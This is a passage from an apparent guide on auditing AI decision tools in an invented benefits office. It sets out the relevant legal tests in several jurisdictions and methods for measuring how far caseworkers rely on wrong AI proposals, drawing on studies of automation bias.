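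The American and European tests give similar results for the job advertisement from the invented office, for which a manager asked a chatbot to draft the selection criteria. Under Kupor's memo, the use is high-impact unless experts validate the criteria against the duties of the job before anyone applies them. According to Data Protection Report, the European draft's exemption for procedural tasks covers a tool that writes up requirements a recruiter has already chosen, but not one that generates them from a broad description. The manager's chatbot generated the criteria from a broad description, and nobody validated them.

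The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidelines a draft on 12 November.

The high-risk rules apply later than lawmakers first planned. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, including benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. The Commission's draft gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems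 into line.

### Laws that turn on the person's role

EU data protection law provides another test. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores. A lender had refused a woman credit, and when she asked SCHUFA about her score, the company argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling matters to any office that buys scores from outside, because the supplier may legally have made the decision before a caseworker reviews the file.

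Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and an organisation judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the wording quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. According to Wilson Elser, the duties begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to for-profit businesses above certain sizes, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

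California's middle condition would still be a useful check. The 2,600 decisions a month in which nobody opened the documents would fail it, but the others could pass even if caseworkers followed the recommender every time.

Colorado has moved closer to the European wording. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law with one that covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. Mondaq reports that it defines the technology broadly, including scores, rankings and recommendations that "make, guide, or assist" a decision. That definition resembles Friedler's question, but the law's duties apply only to tools that materially influence the decision.

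### Comparing outcomes with and without the output

Lawyers apply these tests to documents and descriptions of the work, which don't show what caseworkers would have decided without the tool. A high rate of agreement doesn't show this either, since a caseworker who accepts 96% of the recommender's proposals might have reached most of those decisions alone.

To test whether the recommender influences decisions, the invented office draws 1,000 finished applications at random. It removes the original decision, the recommender's output and any note that reveals either. Three groups of caseworkers then decide every file independently. Group A sees the recommender's summary and proposal, while groups B and C see only the documents. No group sees the fraud score, so the test measures only the recommender's effect. Caseworkers rotate between groups because a few strict ones in the same group could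 otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Nobody decides the same file twice.

Group A, which used the recommender, and group B, which did not, reach different decisions on 70 files. Groups B and C, which both worked without it, differ on 40, because caseworkers disagree about borderline files and the same person may decide differently on different days. About 40 of the 70 differences would therefore probably have occurred without the recommender. It explains the other 70 − 40 = 30 files, so its effect is 3 percentage points rather than 7.

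The uncertainty follows from the usual formula for a difference between two proportions:

standard error = √(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010

Twice the standard error is about 2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. The formula treats the two comparisons as independent, but they share group B, which will usually make the true interval slightly narrower. With 120,000 applications a year, 3 points means about 3,600 different outcomes, with an interval of 1,200 to 6,000. An office that skipped group C would have reported 8,400.

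The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose that of the 70 files, caseworkers refused 45 only with the recommender and 25 only without it. Ordinary disagreement should split about evenly, 20 each way. That leaves roughly 25 extra refusals and 5 extra approvals with the recommender in every 1,000 files. The comparison measures influence, which includes fixing caseworkers' mistakes, so some of the extra refusals may be correct.

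Subtracting the normal disagreement between caseworkers can miss the AI's influence altogether. If caseworkers without AI are equally likely to approve or refuse each of 100 difficult files, two groups of them will differ on about 50. If the recommender now leads everyone in group A to refuse all 100, group A will still differ on about 50 from group B, which works without it. The excess is zero, although refusals in group A have doubled. This is a realistic danger, since organisations often buy such tools to make decisions more consistent.

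Counting refusals in each group would reveal the tool's influence in this example. A more general remedy is for the office to add a fourth group, D, which also sees the recommender, and subtract the average disagreement within the two conditions from the disagreement between them. For the difficult files, this gives 50 − (50 + 0) / 2 = 25. The result is an index of influence, not a count of changed cases. Apart from chance, it is zero only if the tool leaves every file's odds of approval unchanged. If groups A and D differed on 20 of the original 1,000 files, the index would be 70 − (40 + 20) / 2 = 40, which is higher than the simple excess of 30.

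The three-group version takes 1,000 hours at 20 minutes a file, or nearly three weeks for ten caseworkers. Cutting the sample to 300 files would save most of that time, but the same percentages would then give an interval from just below zero to almost 7 points. An office that found "no significant effect" with the smaller sample would have learned very little. Staff may also read more carefully in a test than on an ordinary day, so they should have only the usual time per file. Even then, the result may understate the tool's influence.

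### Which cases people see, and in what order

All four groups received the same files, so the comparison would miss the effect of a tool that chooses the files. Suppose the invented office gives its investigators the month's 500 selected files with and without the fraud score, and they reach the same findings both times. The measured influence would be zero, even though the office had used the score to pick those 500 applicants out of 10,000.

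The office therefore has to make the comparison earlier, at the selection stage. It could ask its investigators to choose 500 applications by the rules they used before the scorer was introduced. If 150 names appear on both their list and the scorer's, the score has led to the investigation of 350 people whom the old rules would not have selected, and another 350 whom those rules would have selected were not investigated.

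To find out what selection does to those people, the office could take the 1,000 highest scores in a month and randomly choose 500 to investigate. If it then refuses 100 of those 500 and 40 of the others, selection changes the result for about 12 in every 100 people selected. Some of the additional refusals will be justified, and others will be of applicants who could not find a document in time. The experiment gives only the total, so someone would have to read the files to tell the two apart.

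The order in which an office handles files also affects outcomes when capacity is short. An applicant at the back of the queue may miss a rent payment or give up, and the record of the eventual decision will not show that the wait contributed. An office that uses a tool to sort its files can measure this effect by handling a random tenth of them in order of arrival and comparing their waiting times and withdrawal rates with those of the other files.

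Files that a tool does not flag also need attention. Under Kupor's memo, when AI checks a hiring file for problems, the absence of a flag cannot replace a certification that the official must give. If caseworkers in the hypothetical office take a low fraud score as a sign that a file is clean, the scorer influences those decisions too.

### The five tools under each test

The table applies the tests to the invented office. The legal columns are readings by analogy, and a lawyer might dispute several of them.

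| Tool | US: principal basis? | EU draft: high-risk? | UK and California: no real human involvement? | Do outcomes change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Yes where nobody opens the documents, otherwise probably not | Yes | Probably, where nobody opens the documents | Yes, by about 3 points |
| Fraud scorer, for selection | Yes, since nobody can trace the score | Yes | Yes, if an investigation counts as a significant decision | Yes, it determines who is investigated |
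| Letter drafter | No, if a caseworker properly reviews the draft | Probably not, if the decision is already made | No | Yes, fewer applicants reply in time |
| Public chatbot | Probably not, as the office makes no decision | Probably not, while it only explains the rules | No | Not tested |
| Meeting-note taker | Probably not | Unclear | No | Not tested |

The fraud scorer gets much the same result under every law. The results for the recommender differ because some laws depend on what the caseworker did with the file, while the European one depends on what the tool is for. The other three tools fall largely outside the legal tests, but the letter drafter shows why that is a poor reason to leave them off the map.

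The letter drafter mostly writes to applicants after a caseworker has made a decision, but it can also influence decisions because it drafts investigators' requests for documents, and the office refuses people who do not reply in time. Suppose the office sends the drafted request to 1,000 applicants and the old standard letter to another 1,000, assigned at random. If 720 people reply in time to the drafted letter and 780 to the standard one, the drafted letter's reply rate is 6 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points. A manager then reads the letters and finds that the drafts put the deadline in the fourth paragraph, which may explain the gap.

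The public chatbot is harder to classify because the person asking makes the decision it informs. Someone who wrongly learns from it that students cannot claim may never apply, which leaves no official decision for a lawyer to examine. The nearest example in the European draft is a tool that helps people understand or complete a loan application. The Commission does not classify that tool as high-risk. The office could still measure the chatbot's effect by showing it to half of its website's visitors for a month and the old help page to the other half, then comparing how many in each group apply.

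For the meeting notes, the closest European example is software that summarises a conversation between a caseworker and an applicant. The Commission exempts it if the caseworker was present and can check the summary. The office's notes don't meet that condition, because the colleague who reads them months later was not in the meeting. However, the supplier sells the product for meetings of any kind and may never have intended it for benefit decisions. The notes end up in perhaps ten files a month, too few for a comparison of 1,000. A manager would do better to read those ten files and check whether the reasons for each decision depend on something that appears only in the notes.

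## Measuring how far staff rely on the output

In the invented benefits office, the recommender changes about 3 in every 100 decisions, but the comparison behind this figure did not show whether caseworkers notice when the recommender is wrong. The agreement rate, the share of outputs that staff accept, is a poor measure of this, since staff may accept an output simply because it is right. Managers often use it because most case systems already record it.

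Suppose the example office gives its caseworkers 400 applications with known answers, along with the recommender's summaries and proposals. The recommender is right on 360 applications and wrong on 40.

| | Caseworkers follow it | Caseworkers reject it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender right | 356 | 4 | 360 |
| Recommender wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

Agreement is 380 out of 400, or 95%. Two other rates describe the caseworkers' reliance much better:

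over-reliance rate = wrong outputs followed / all wrong outputs = 24 / 40 = 60%

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs = 4 / 360 ≈ 1%

These caseworkers almost never reject a correct proposal, but they accept 60% of the wrong ones. The 60% is based on only 40 files with wrong proposals, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 75%. To narrow that to about 10 points either way, the office would need roughly 90 wrong proposals, which means 900 files if the recommender is wrong on a tenth of them.

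A 95% agreement rate doesn't show how well staff check a tool's output. If a tool makes 400 proposals, 360 of them right, and caseworkers accept 380, they must have accepted at least 20 of the 40 wrong ones and may have accepted them all. The over-reliance rate could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Caseworkers who made no mistakes would agree with the tool only 90% of the time. An agreement rate above the tool's accuracy is a warning sign, but an office can notice it only if it has measured that accuracy.

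Establishing the known answers takes the most work. In the invented office, two senior caseworkers decide each file from the documents, without seeing the recommender's output or each other's decision, and a third settles any difference. Showing them the output would save time, but they might then repeat its mistakes in the answer key. Successful appeals would be a poor substitute for this work. They come only from people the office refused who had the energy to appeal, so they would reveal almost no wrong approvals.

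### Recording the person's own judgement first

The over-reliance rate counts every wrong proposal that gets through, including those that matched a mistake the caseworker would have made anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference matters, particularly from an ethical point of view. In their method, a person decides, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. They count only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

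relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Suppose the caseworkers in the audit had decided each file from the documents before seeing the recommender's proposal, with the same final results. On the 40 files where the recommender was wrong, they had first reached the right decision on 22 and kept it on 16, so their relative self-reliance is 16/22, or 73%. On the 360 files where it was right, they had first been wrong on 12 and switched to the right decision on 8, so their relative AI reliance is 8/12, or 67%.

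In 18 of the 24 cases where a wrong proposal got through, the caseworker had already made the same mistake. She gave up a right decision in only 6. The recommender corrected 8 mistakes and caused 6, which raised the number of right decisions from 370 to 372. Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical might prevent the 6, but it would do little about the 18, which clearer rules or better documents would probably do more to prevent. The estimate of harm will still use the 60%, because a wrong decision harms the applicant whoever made the mistake first.

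These ratios are imprecise because they use only a small part of the sample. With 22 and 12 cases, the 95% intervals run from about 50% to 89% and 35% to 90%.

Reading one ratio without the other can also mislead. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Participants who saw the AI's advice without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could largely recognise wrong advice. But these participants also kept their first answer 70% of the time when the advice was right, so they seem to have stuck to their answers whether the advice was right or wrong. Before seeing the advice, they had been right on 55.5% of the reviews, little better than guessing.

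Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone. The invented office meets that standard, because 93% of its decisions are right, against 92.5% for the caseworkers alone and 90% for the recommender alone. But its caseworkers still accept 60% of the recommender's wrong proposals, so a benefits office should set itself a stricter standard.

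Researchers have not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten compared only the advice with the final decision, while another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two looked at how far the technology dominates the person, for better or worse. The choice of measure affects the result. In the invented audit, the simple comparison counts the 18 shared mistakes as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' approach leaves them out. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so an office should use their methods but not their percentages.

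### What the 2026 studies found

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from a language model, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75%. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, rejecting right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. About two-thirds of the overrides were therefore mistakes, and participants made the right decision in about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the advice.

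These figures imply that the car buyers followed 61% of the wrong advice, almost the same share as in the invented office. But they agreed with only 69.5% of the advice overall, compared with 95% in the office, because they also rejected 28% of the right advice. A manager comparing override rates would have wrongly concluded that the car buyers were much better at catching errors.

Mishra and colleagues also varied how much of the AI's reasoning people could see. Participants overrode the advice in 35.1% of trials with the plainest display and 25.9% with the fullest. The share of wrong advice they caught fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, but they made more right decisions overall because they accepted more of the right advice. A falling override rate can therefore accompany both better decisions and weaker checking. The participants were ordinary buyers, and the experiment excluded professional car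 dealers, who might have caught more of the wrong advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets. The datasets covered 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists looking for skin cancer and doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When they disagreed and the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer 80% of the time.

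The 80% looks reassuring, but people who rarely change their minds will reject most wrong advice without recognising it. Berger and colleagues separate the two explanations with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a real signal from noise. Let H be the share of right advice that people adopt after disagreeing with it, and F the share of wrong advice. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. The standard formulas are:

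discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell right advice from wrong, and a positive c means that they tend to reject advice of either kind. With H at 34% and F at 20%, d′ is about 0.4 and c about 0.6, so people in these datasets were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to change their minds. In the invented office, H is 67% and F is 27% (6 of 22), which gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.1. Its caseworkers are somewhat better at telling good proposals from bad ones and have little preference for accepting or rejecting them. Measuring d′ and c separately is useful because a warning to "be careful" will probably raise c, and caseworkers will then reject more right proposals along with the wrong ones.

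### The instruments

Few organisations will run experiments on every workflow. The table lists seven ways to measure reliance, with rough estimates of the staff time each would take in the invented office, assuming 20 minutes a file.

| Instrument | Cost in the invented office | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer cases | About 400 hours for 400 files, two-thirds of it for senior staff | Staff take more care than usual |
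| Judging before seeing the output | A few more minutes a file, and the time the tool would have saved | People defend their first answer, so reliance looks lower than it is |
| Override log | A day to extract, and about 70 hours to check 200 files | A mistaken override looks like vigilance |
| Review times | Two days for an analyst | An open file looks like a file that someone has read |
| Edit distance on drafts | Three days for an analyst | A tiny but vital correction hardly counts |
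| Interviews | About 40 hours for 15 people | People misjudge their own habits |
| Past malfunctions | Two weeks for an analyst, if the office kept the outputs | The "correct" output may itself be wrong |

Known-answer cases measure both rates directly, as long as the wrong outputs resemble the tool's real mistakes. An obvious error, such as proposing a pension for a six-year-old, would not test reliance. The office should collect errors that the recommender has made, such as reading a weekly rent as a monthly one. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can also be partly correct. A summary may have the income right and the rent wrong, so the caseworker doesn't simply accept or reject it. The office can list the five or six facts each decision depends on and score each one separately.

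Asking people to make a judgement before they see the output is the only direct way to see how the output changes one person's mind, but it also changes how they work. A caseworker who has already made a decision may defend it, while one who sees the proposal first may never form her own view. The office in this example should therefore use the method on a sample and not present the result as how staff normally work.

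Some organisations might want to make independent judgement permanent. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and the AI decide separately and a second person casts the deciding vote if they disagree. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the advice directly, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It was also worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, because people working alone often make the same mistakes as the AI.

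Override logs take little effort to keep but are easily misread. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends also looking at the reasons for rejection, the time spent on reviews and individual cases. The office can use its log to estimate over-reliance by checking samples of accepted and overridden proposals. Suppose caseworkers accept 950 of every 1,000 proposals and override 50. Senior staff check 100 accepted proposals and find 8 wrong, then check 100 overridden ones and find 80 wrong. Of every 1,000 proposals, caseworkers would then accept about 76 wrong ones (8% of 950) and catch about 40 (80% of 50). The over-reliance rate, meaning the share of wrong proposals that caseworkers accept, would be 76 / (76 + 40), or about 66%.

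Allowing for uncertainty gives a range of about 45 to 78%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 8 errors among the accepted proposals, so the office should spend any extra checking time on accepted proposals. Many organisations instead review only the overrides, because those are the cases where a caseworker departed from the system and someone wants a reason.

Review times can show that a caseworker did not check a proposal carefully, but not that she did. In the 2,600 applications a month where nobody opened the documents, the caseworker cannot have compared the proposal with them. If a file stayed open for twenty minutes, she may have been reading it closely or may have been away from her desk. Averages are particularly unhelpful because a few long reviews can raise them. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors answering patients' questions, doctors took an average of 27.9 seconds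 to handle an AI-drafted answer and 52.0 seconds to write their own. The standard deviation for the AI drafts was 39.9 seconds, larger than the average, so many of the reviews were probably very short. The invented office would learn more from the share of files that caseworkers decided in under a minute. It could also compare the times for right and wrong proposals in the 400-case audit, since caseworkers who notice a problem usually slow down.

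For drafts, an analyst can compare the AI's text with the version that staff sent. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a share between 0 and 1. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of volunteers writing audio descriptions for videos, found a correlation of 0.68 between this measure and the time people spent, so it reflects effort. But people kept 93% of the text on average when the drafts were good and 67% when they were weaker. Light editing may therefore mean that the AI letter drafter writes well.

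Results also vary between workplaces. The doctors in *Editing with AI* edited only 23.6% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent.

The distance also doesn't measure meaning. *MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on writing with language models, shows that a character count underestimates factual corrections. If a caseworker in the invented office changes a deadline from 3 May to 8 May, she edits one character and may save someone's application, while a colleague who rewrites the greeting edits thirty. Analysts should therefore count changes to dates, amounts and names separately.

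Interviews are a poor way to measure how much people rely on a tool. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people believed they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so self-reports explained only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Interviews are better for finding out why people rely on a tool. A caseworker can explain that she stopped overriding the recommender because each override required a half-page form, a reason that no log would show.

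### Work without an accept button

Accepting and rejecting are clear acts when the output is a proposal to approve or refuse. They are much less clear when a policy officer spends an afternoon with a chatbot, asking for a plan, then a table, then a better table. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose measuring how much of the work such a person has handed over. Software records the person's keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and a language model divides the record into steps. For each step that involved AI, the model estimates the steps that an average person would have needed without it. If the observed work has n steps and the estimated version without AI has m, then:

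offloading score = (m − n) / m

A caseworker in the invented office might take four steps with the recommender: read its summary, open one payslip, accept the proposal and sign. Without it, she might have needed ten, including opening five documents and working out income and rent. Her score would be (10 − 4) / 10, or 0.6.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 experienced freelance developers, who built web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four, since earlier research shows that people rely more on tools under time pressure. The average score was 0.451 in the short sessions and 0.308 in the long ones, a statistically significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly on two common alternative measures, the share of AI-written code that developers kept and their own ratings of mental effort. But developers in the short sessions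 kept almost three times as large a share of the code (15.2% against 5.2%), and with only 20 people in each group the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The score depends on a guess about how an average person would have worked, although human judges found more than 85% of a sample of the estimated steps plausible. It measures how much work people hand over, not whether errors get through. Padmakumar and colleagues found that developers with higher scores generally understood their finished programs less well, but a few combined fairly high scores with good understanding because they had used the AI to learn. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a workflow more closely. A benefits office probably could not justify recording everyone's screen just to identify workflows that need a closer look.

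### Learning from a malfunction

When a tool goes wrong for a while and staff carry on working, the organisation gets an unplanned test of how far they rely on it. A well-documented case comes from Allegheny County in the United States. In August 2016, the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 for calls to its child welfare hotline, to help staff decide which families to investigate. The highest-risk cases were labelled "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a fault in its database queries had returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff had been seeing wrong scores.

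*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores on workers' screens with recalculated scores for 11,802 referrals. Workers investigated 66% of the cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, against about 30% of the rest. The results largely supported these decisions. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, but for only 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Workers corrected overstated scores much less, except at the very top of the scale.

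The 57% includes some families that workers would have investigated without any label, so it is not an over-reliance rate. The "correct" score was only the model's estimate with the right inputs, and most of the errors were small. Still, the workers were trained staff deciding real cases, which experiments with crowd workers cannot replicate, and deliberately showing such staff wrong scores would be unethical. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers benefited from still being able to see the original records and from having learned the job before the tool arrived.

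An office can use its malfunctions in this way only if it has stored each output as staff saw it, because recalculating an old score with today's software will not reproduce the fault. The invented office should therefore save the recommender's proposal, the software version and the time with every decision. This takes little effort if the office starts before something breaks.

### Whether people behave differently when tested

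Caseworkers who know that someone is testing them will probably read more carefully, so an announced audit will make over-reliance look rarer than it is. Forensic laboratories have the same problem with announced proficiency tests. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center addresses it by slipping mock cases into its examiners' normal work. A separate quality division prepares the cases, copies the police force's usual packaging and may mark bullets with ultraviolet ink, which the examiners cannot see, so that it can later check which gun fired them. The firearms section aims for mock cases equal to about 5% of its monthly output, or one a month. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the centre also runs blind tests in toxicology,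 fingerprints and other sections, alongside its announced ones.

Between December 2015 and June 2021 the firearms section completed 51 mock cases without an unsatisfactory result. But examiners returned "inconclusive" on 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer, and the laboratory does not count that as an error. A benefits office would need a similar rule for how to count files that caseworkers pass to a senior colleague instead of following or rejecting a planted proposal, and it should report those files separately.

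The invented office could choose 40 old applications that the recommender got wrong, change the names and dates, and check that the recommender still makes the same mistakes. It would then add them to the normal queue over a month. Preparing the files might take two hours each, or about 80 hours in total, and the exercise would also use 13 hours of caseworkers' time. Someone must also make sure that the invented applicants receive no money and do not distort the statistics.

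Planted cases can change how people work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T present in only a tenth of the trials. Adding 50 trials with a known T to every 250 ordinary ones made the students better at finding the T in the ordinary ones. Later experiments suggested that this happened because targets seemed more common, and that the benefit hardly extended to targets that looked different. In the invented office, where 10,000 applications already contain about 1,000 real errors, forty planted ones would be too few to make errors seem more common. But if all forty were about rent, caseworkers might start to check only rent.

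Planted cases must also look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a system that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of airport luggage, and noted in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the images look unrealistic. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes will do well in the test without getting better at finding real weapons.

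For most offices, checking finished decisions is simpler, because staff can't go back and take more care over them. In the invented office, the sample from the override log gave an over-reliance rate of 66% in ordinary work, compared with 60% in the announced audit. A lower rate in the audit is what one would expect if caseworkers took more care when tested, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

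### When measurement becomes surveillance

Hiding the test makes the other common objection harder to answer. Staff may reasonably fear that an employer who plants false files, times their reading and counts their overrides will use the results against them. The fear is realistic, because airport screening already uses test results this way. Becker and colleagues describe how the inserted weapon images are also used to monitor individual screeners, who must take remedial training if their monthly performance falls below a set standard. That may be justified when the job is finding bombs, but caseworkers who expect a score might override a few good proposals every week to look independent, which would damage both the data and the decisions.

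Young, who warned against scoring individuals by their AI use, proposes reporting only on groups above a minimum size. In the invented office, the auditor could replace names with codes, publish no results for groups of fewer than ten people and destroy the list of codes once the report is finished. The office should tell staff in advance that it will plant false files, what it will record and who will see the records, but not which files they are.

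Small sample size is another reason not to score individuals. If ten caseworkers share the 40 wrong outputs, each sees four. A caseworker who follows wrong outputs 60% of the time in the long run would follow all four about 13% of the time, and at most one about 18% of the time. The same person could look like the worst in the team or one of the best by luck. Reliable individual scores would need far more planted files, and therefore far more of the intrusion that staff object to.

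Group averages can hide a serious problem. If a team misses 60% of errors, everyone may be missing some, or six people may be accepting everything while four check properly. The auditor can report how widely results vary without naming anyone, though with only four files per person, much of the variation will be due to chance. If the records show that somebody approves every application without opening a document, a manager may feel bound to act. The office should therefore decide before the audit starts what would justify identifying a person, and include this in the notice to staff.

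## What drives reliance, and whether staff can still work without the tool

Caseworkers in the invented office accept about 60% of the recommender's wrong proposals, but that figure covers only one tool, one group of staff and one month. An organisation with forty workflows will not audit them all. Research on what makes people follow bad advice can help it decide where to measure first and judge whether a rate is likely to rise or fall afterwards. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's diagnosis with a known answer.

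### Trials that gave doctors wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of doctors in Pakistan. Those who saw deliberate errors in the AI's advice on three of six written cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the tool, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores are averages over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the gap on the flawed cases was closer to 28 points.

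*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a remedy. It gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's advice, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light would also stay green for any mistake that all the models share.

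Errors get through in ordinary work too. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model gave advice inside the patient record. Doctors who reviewed the records found actively harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of these (58%) reached the final notes. The tool also helped clinicians remove a risk from their own first notes in 118 cases, so taking it away would have had a downside.

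In one large experiment, however, specialists improved on bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 American critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Always following the AI's recommendation would have led to the best choice, as judged by an expert panel, in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendation made the best choice in 56.3%, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a little more or less fluid. An override log would record that as a rejection, although the advice had shaped the decision. Physicians who saw the recommendation also chose exactly that treatment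 in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% for physicians without AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

### Expertise

Experts usually follow wrong advice less often than beginners, but they can also reject more of the right advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compared non-experts on an art task with professionals on a dermatology task. Misleading AI reduced the non-experts' performance from 51% to 34%, and the professionals' from 51% to 44%. When the professionals had been right and the AI wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the non-experts. When they had been wrong and the AI right, they switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

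*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found a similar pattern within one profession. When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, professors accepted its answer in 66% of cases, senior trainees in 84% and junior trainees in 80%. The AI was usually right, and when professors rejected its advice, their final diagnosis was correct only 42% of the time.

The evidence is mixed on how far expertise protects people from wrong AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. But the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment still lost almost half of their accuracy. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors wrongly answered 66% of the questions where the AI's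 label was wrong, compared with 76% for lay participants. The two groups did not differ significantly when they saw only the AI's written reasoning.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating seniority as expertise. Being able to check the particular output in front of them is what protects people. A caseworker with twenty years' experience of housing claims is a beginner when the file contains a foreign bank letter. An office should therefore group its audit results by type of file as well as by length of service.

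Asking staff what they think of AI is a weaker guide. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an incorrect AI classification of patients influenced most physicians' treatment decisions, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought it was. The review did find that people with negative attitudes agreed with AI less often, but none of its studies had tested whether those attitudes affected performance.

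### Explanations and citations

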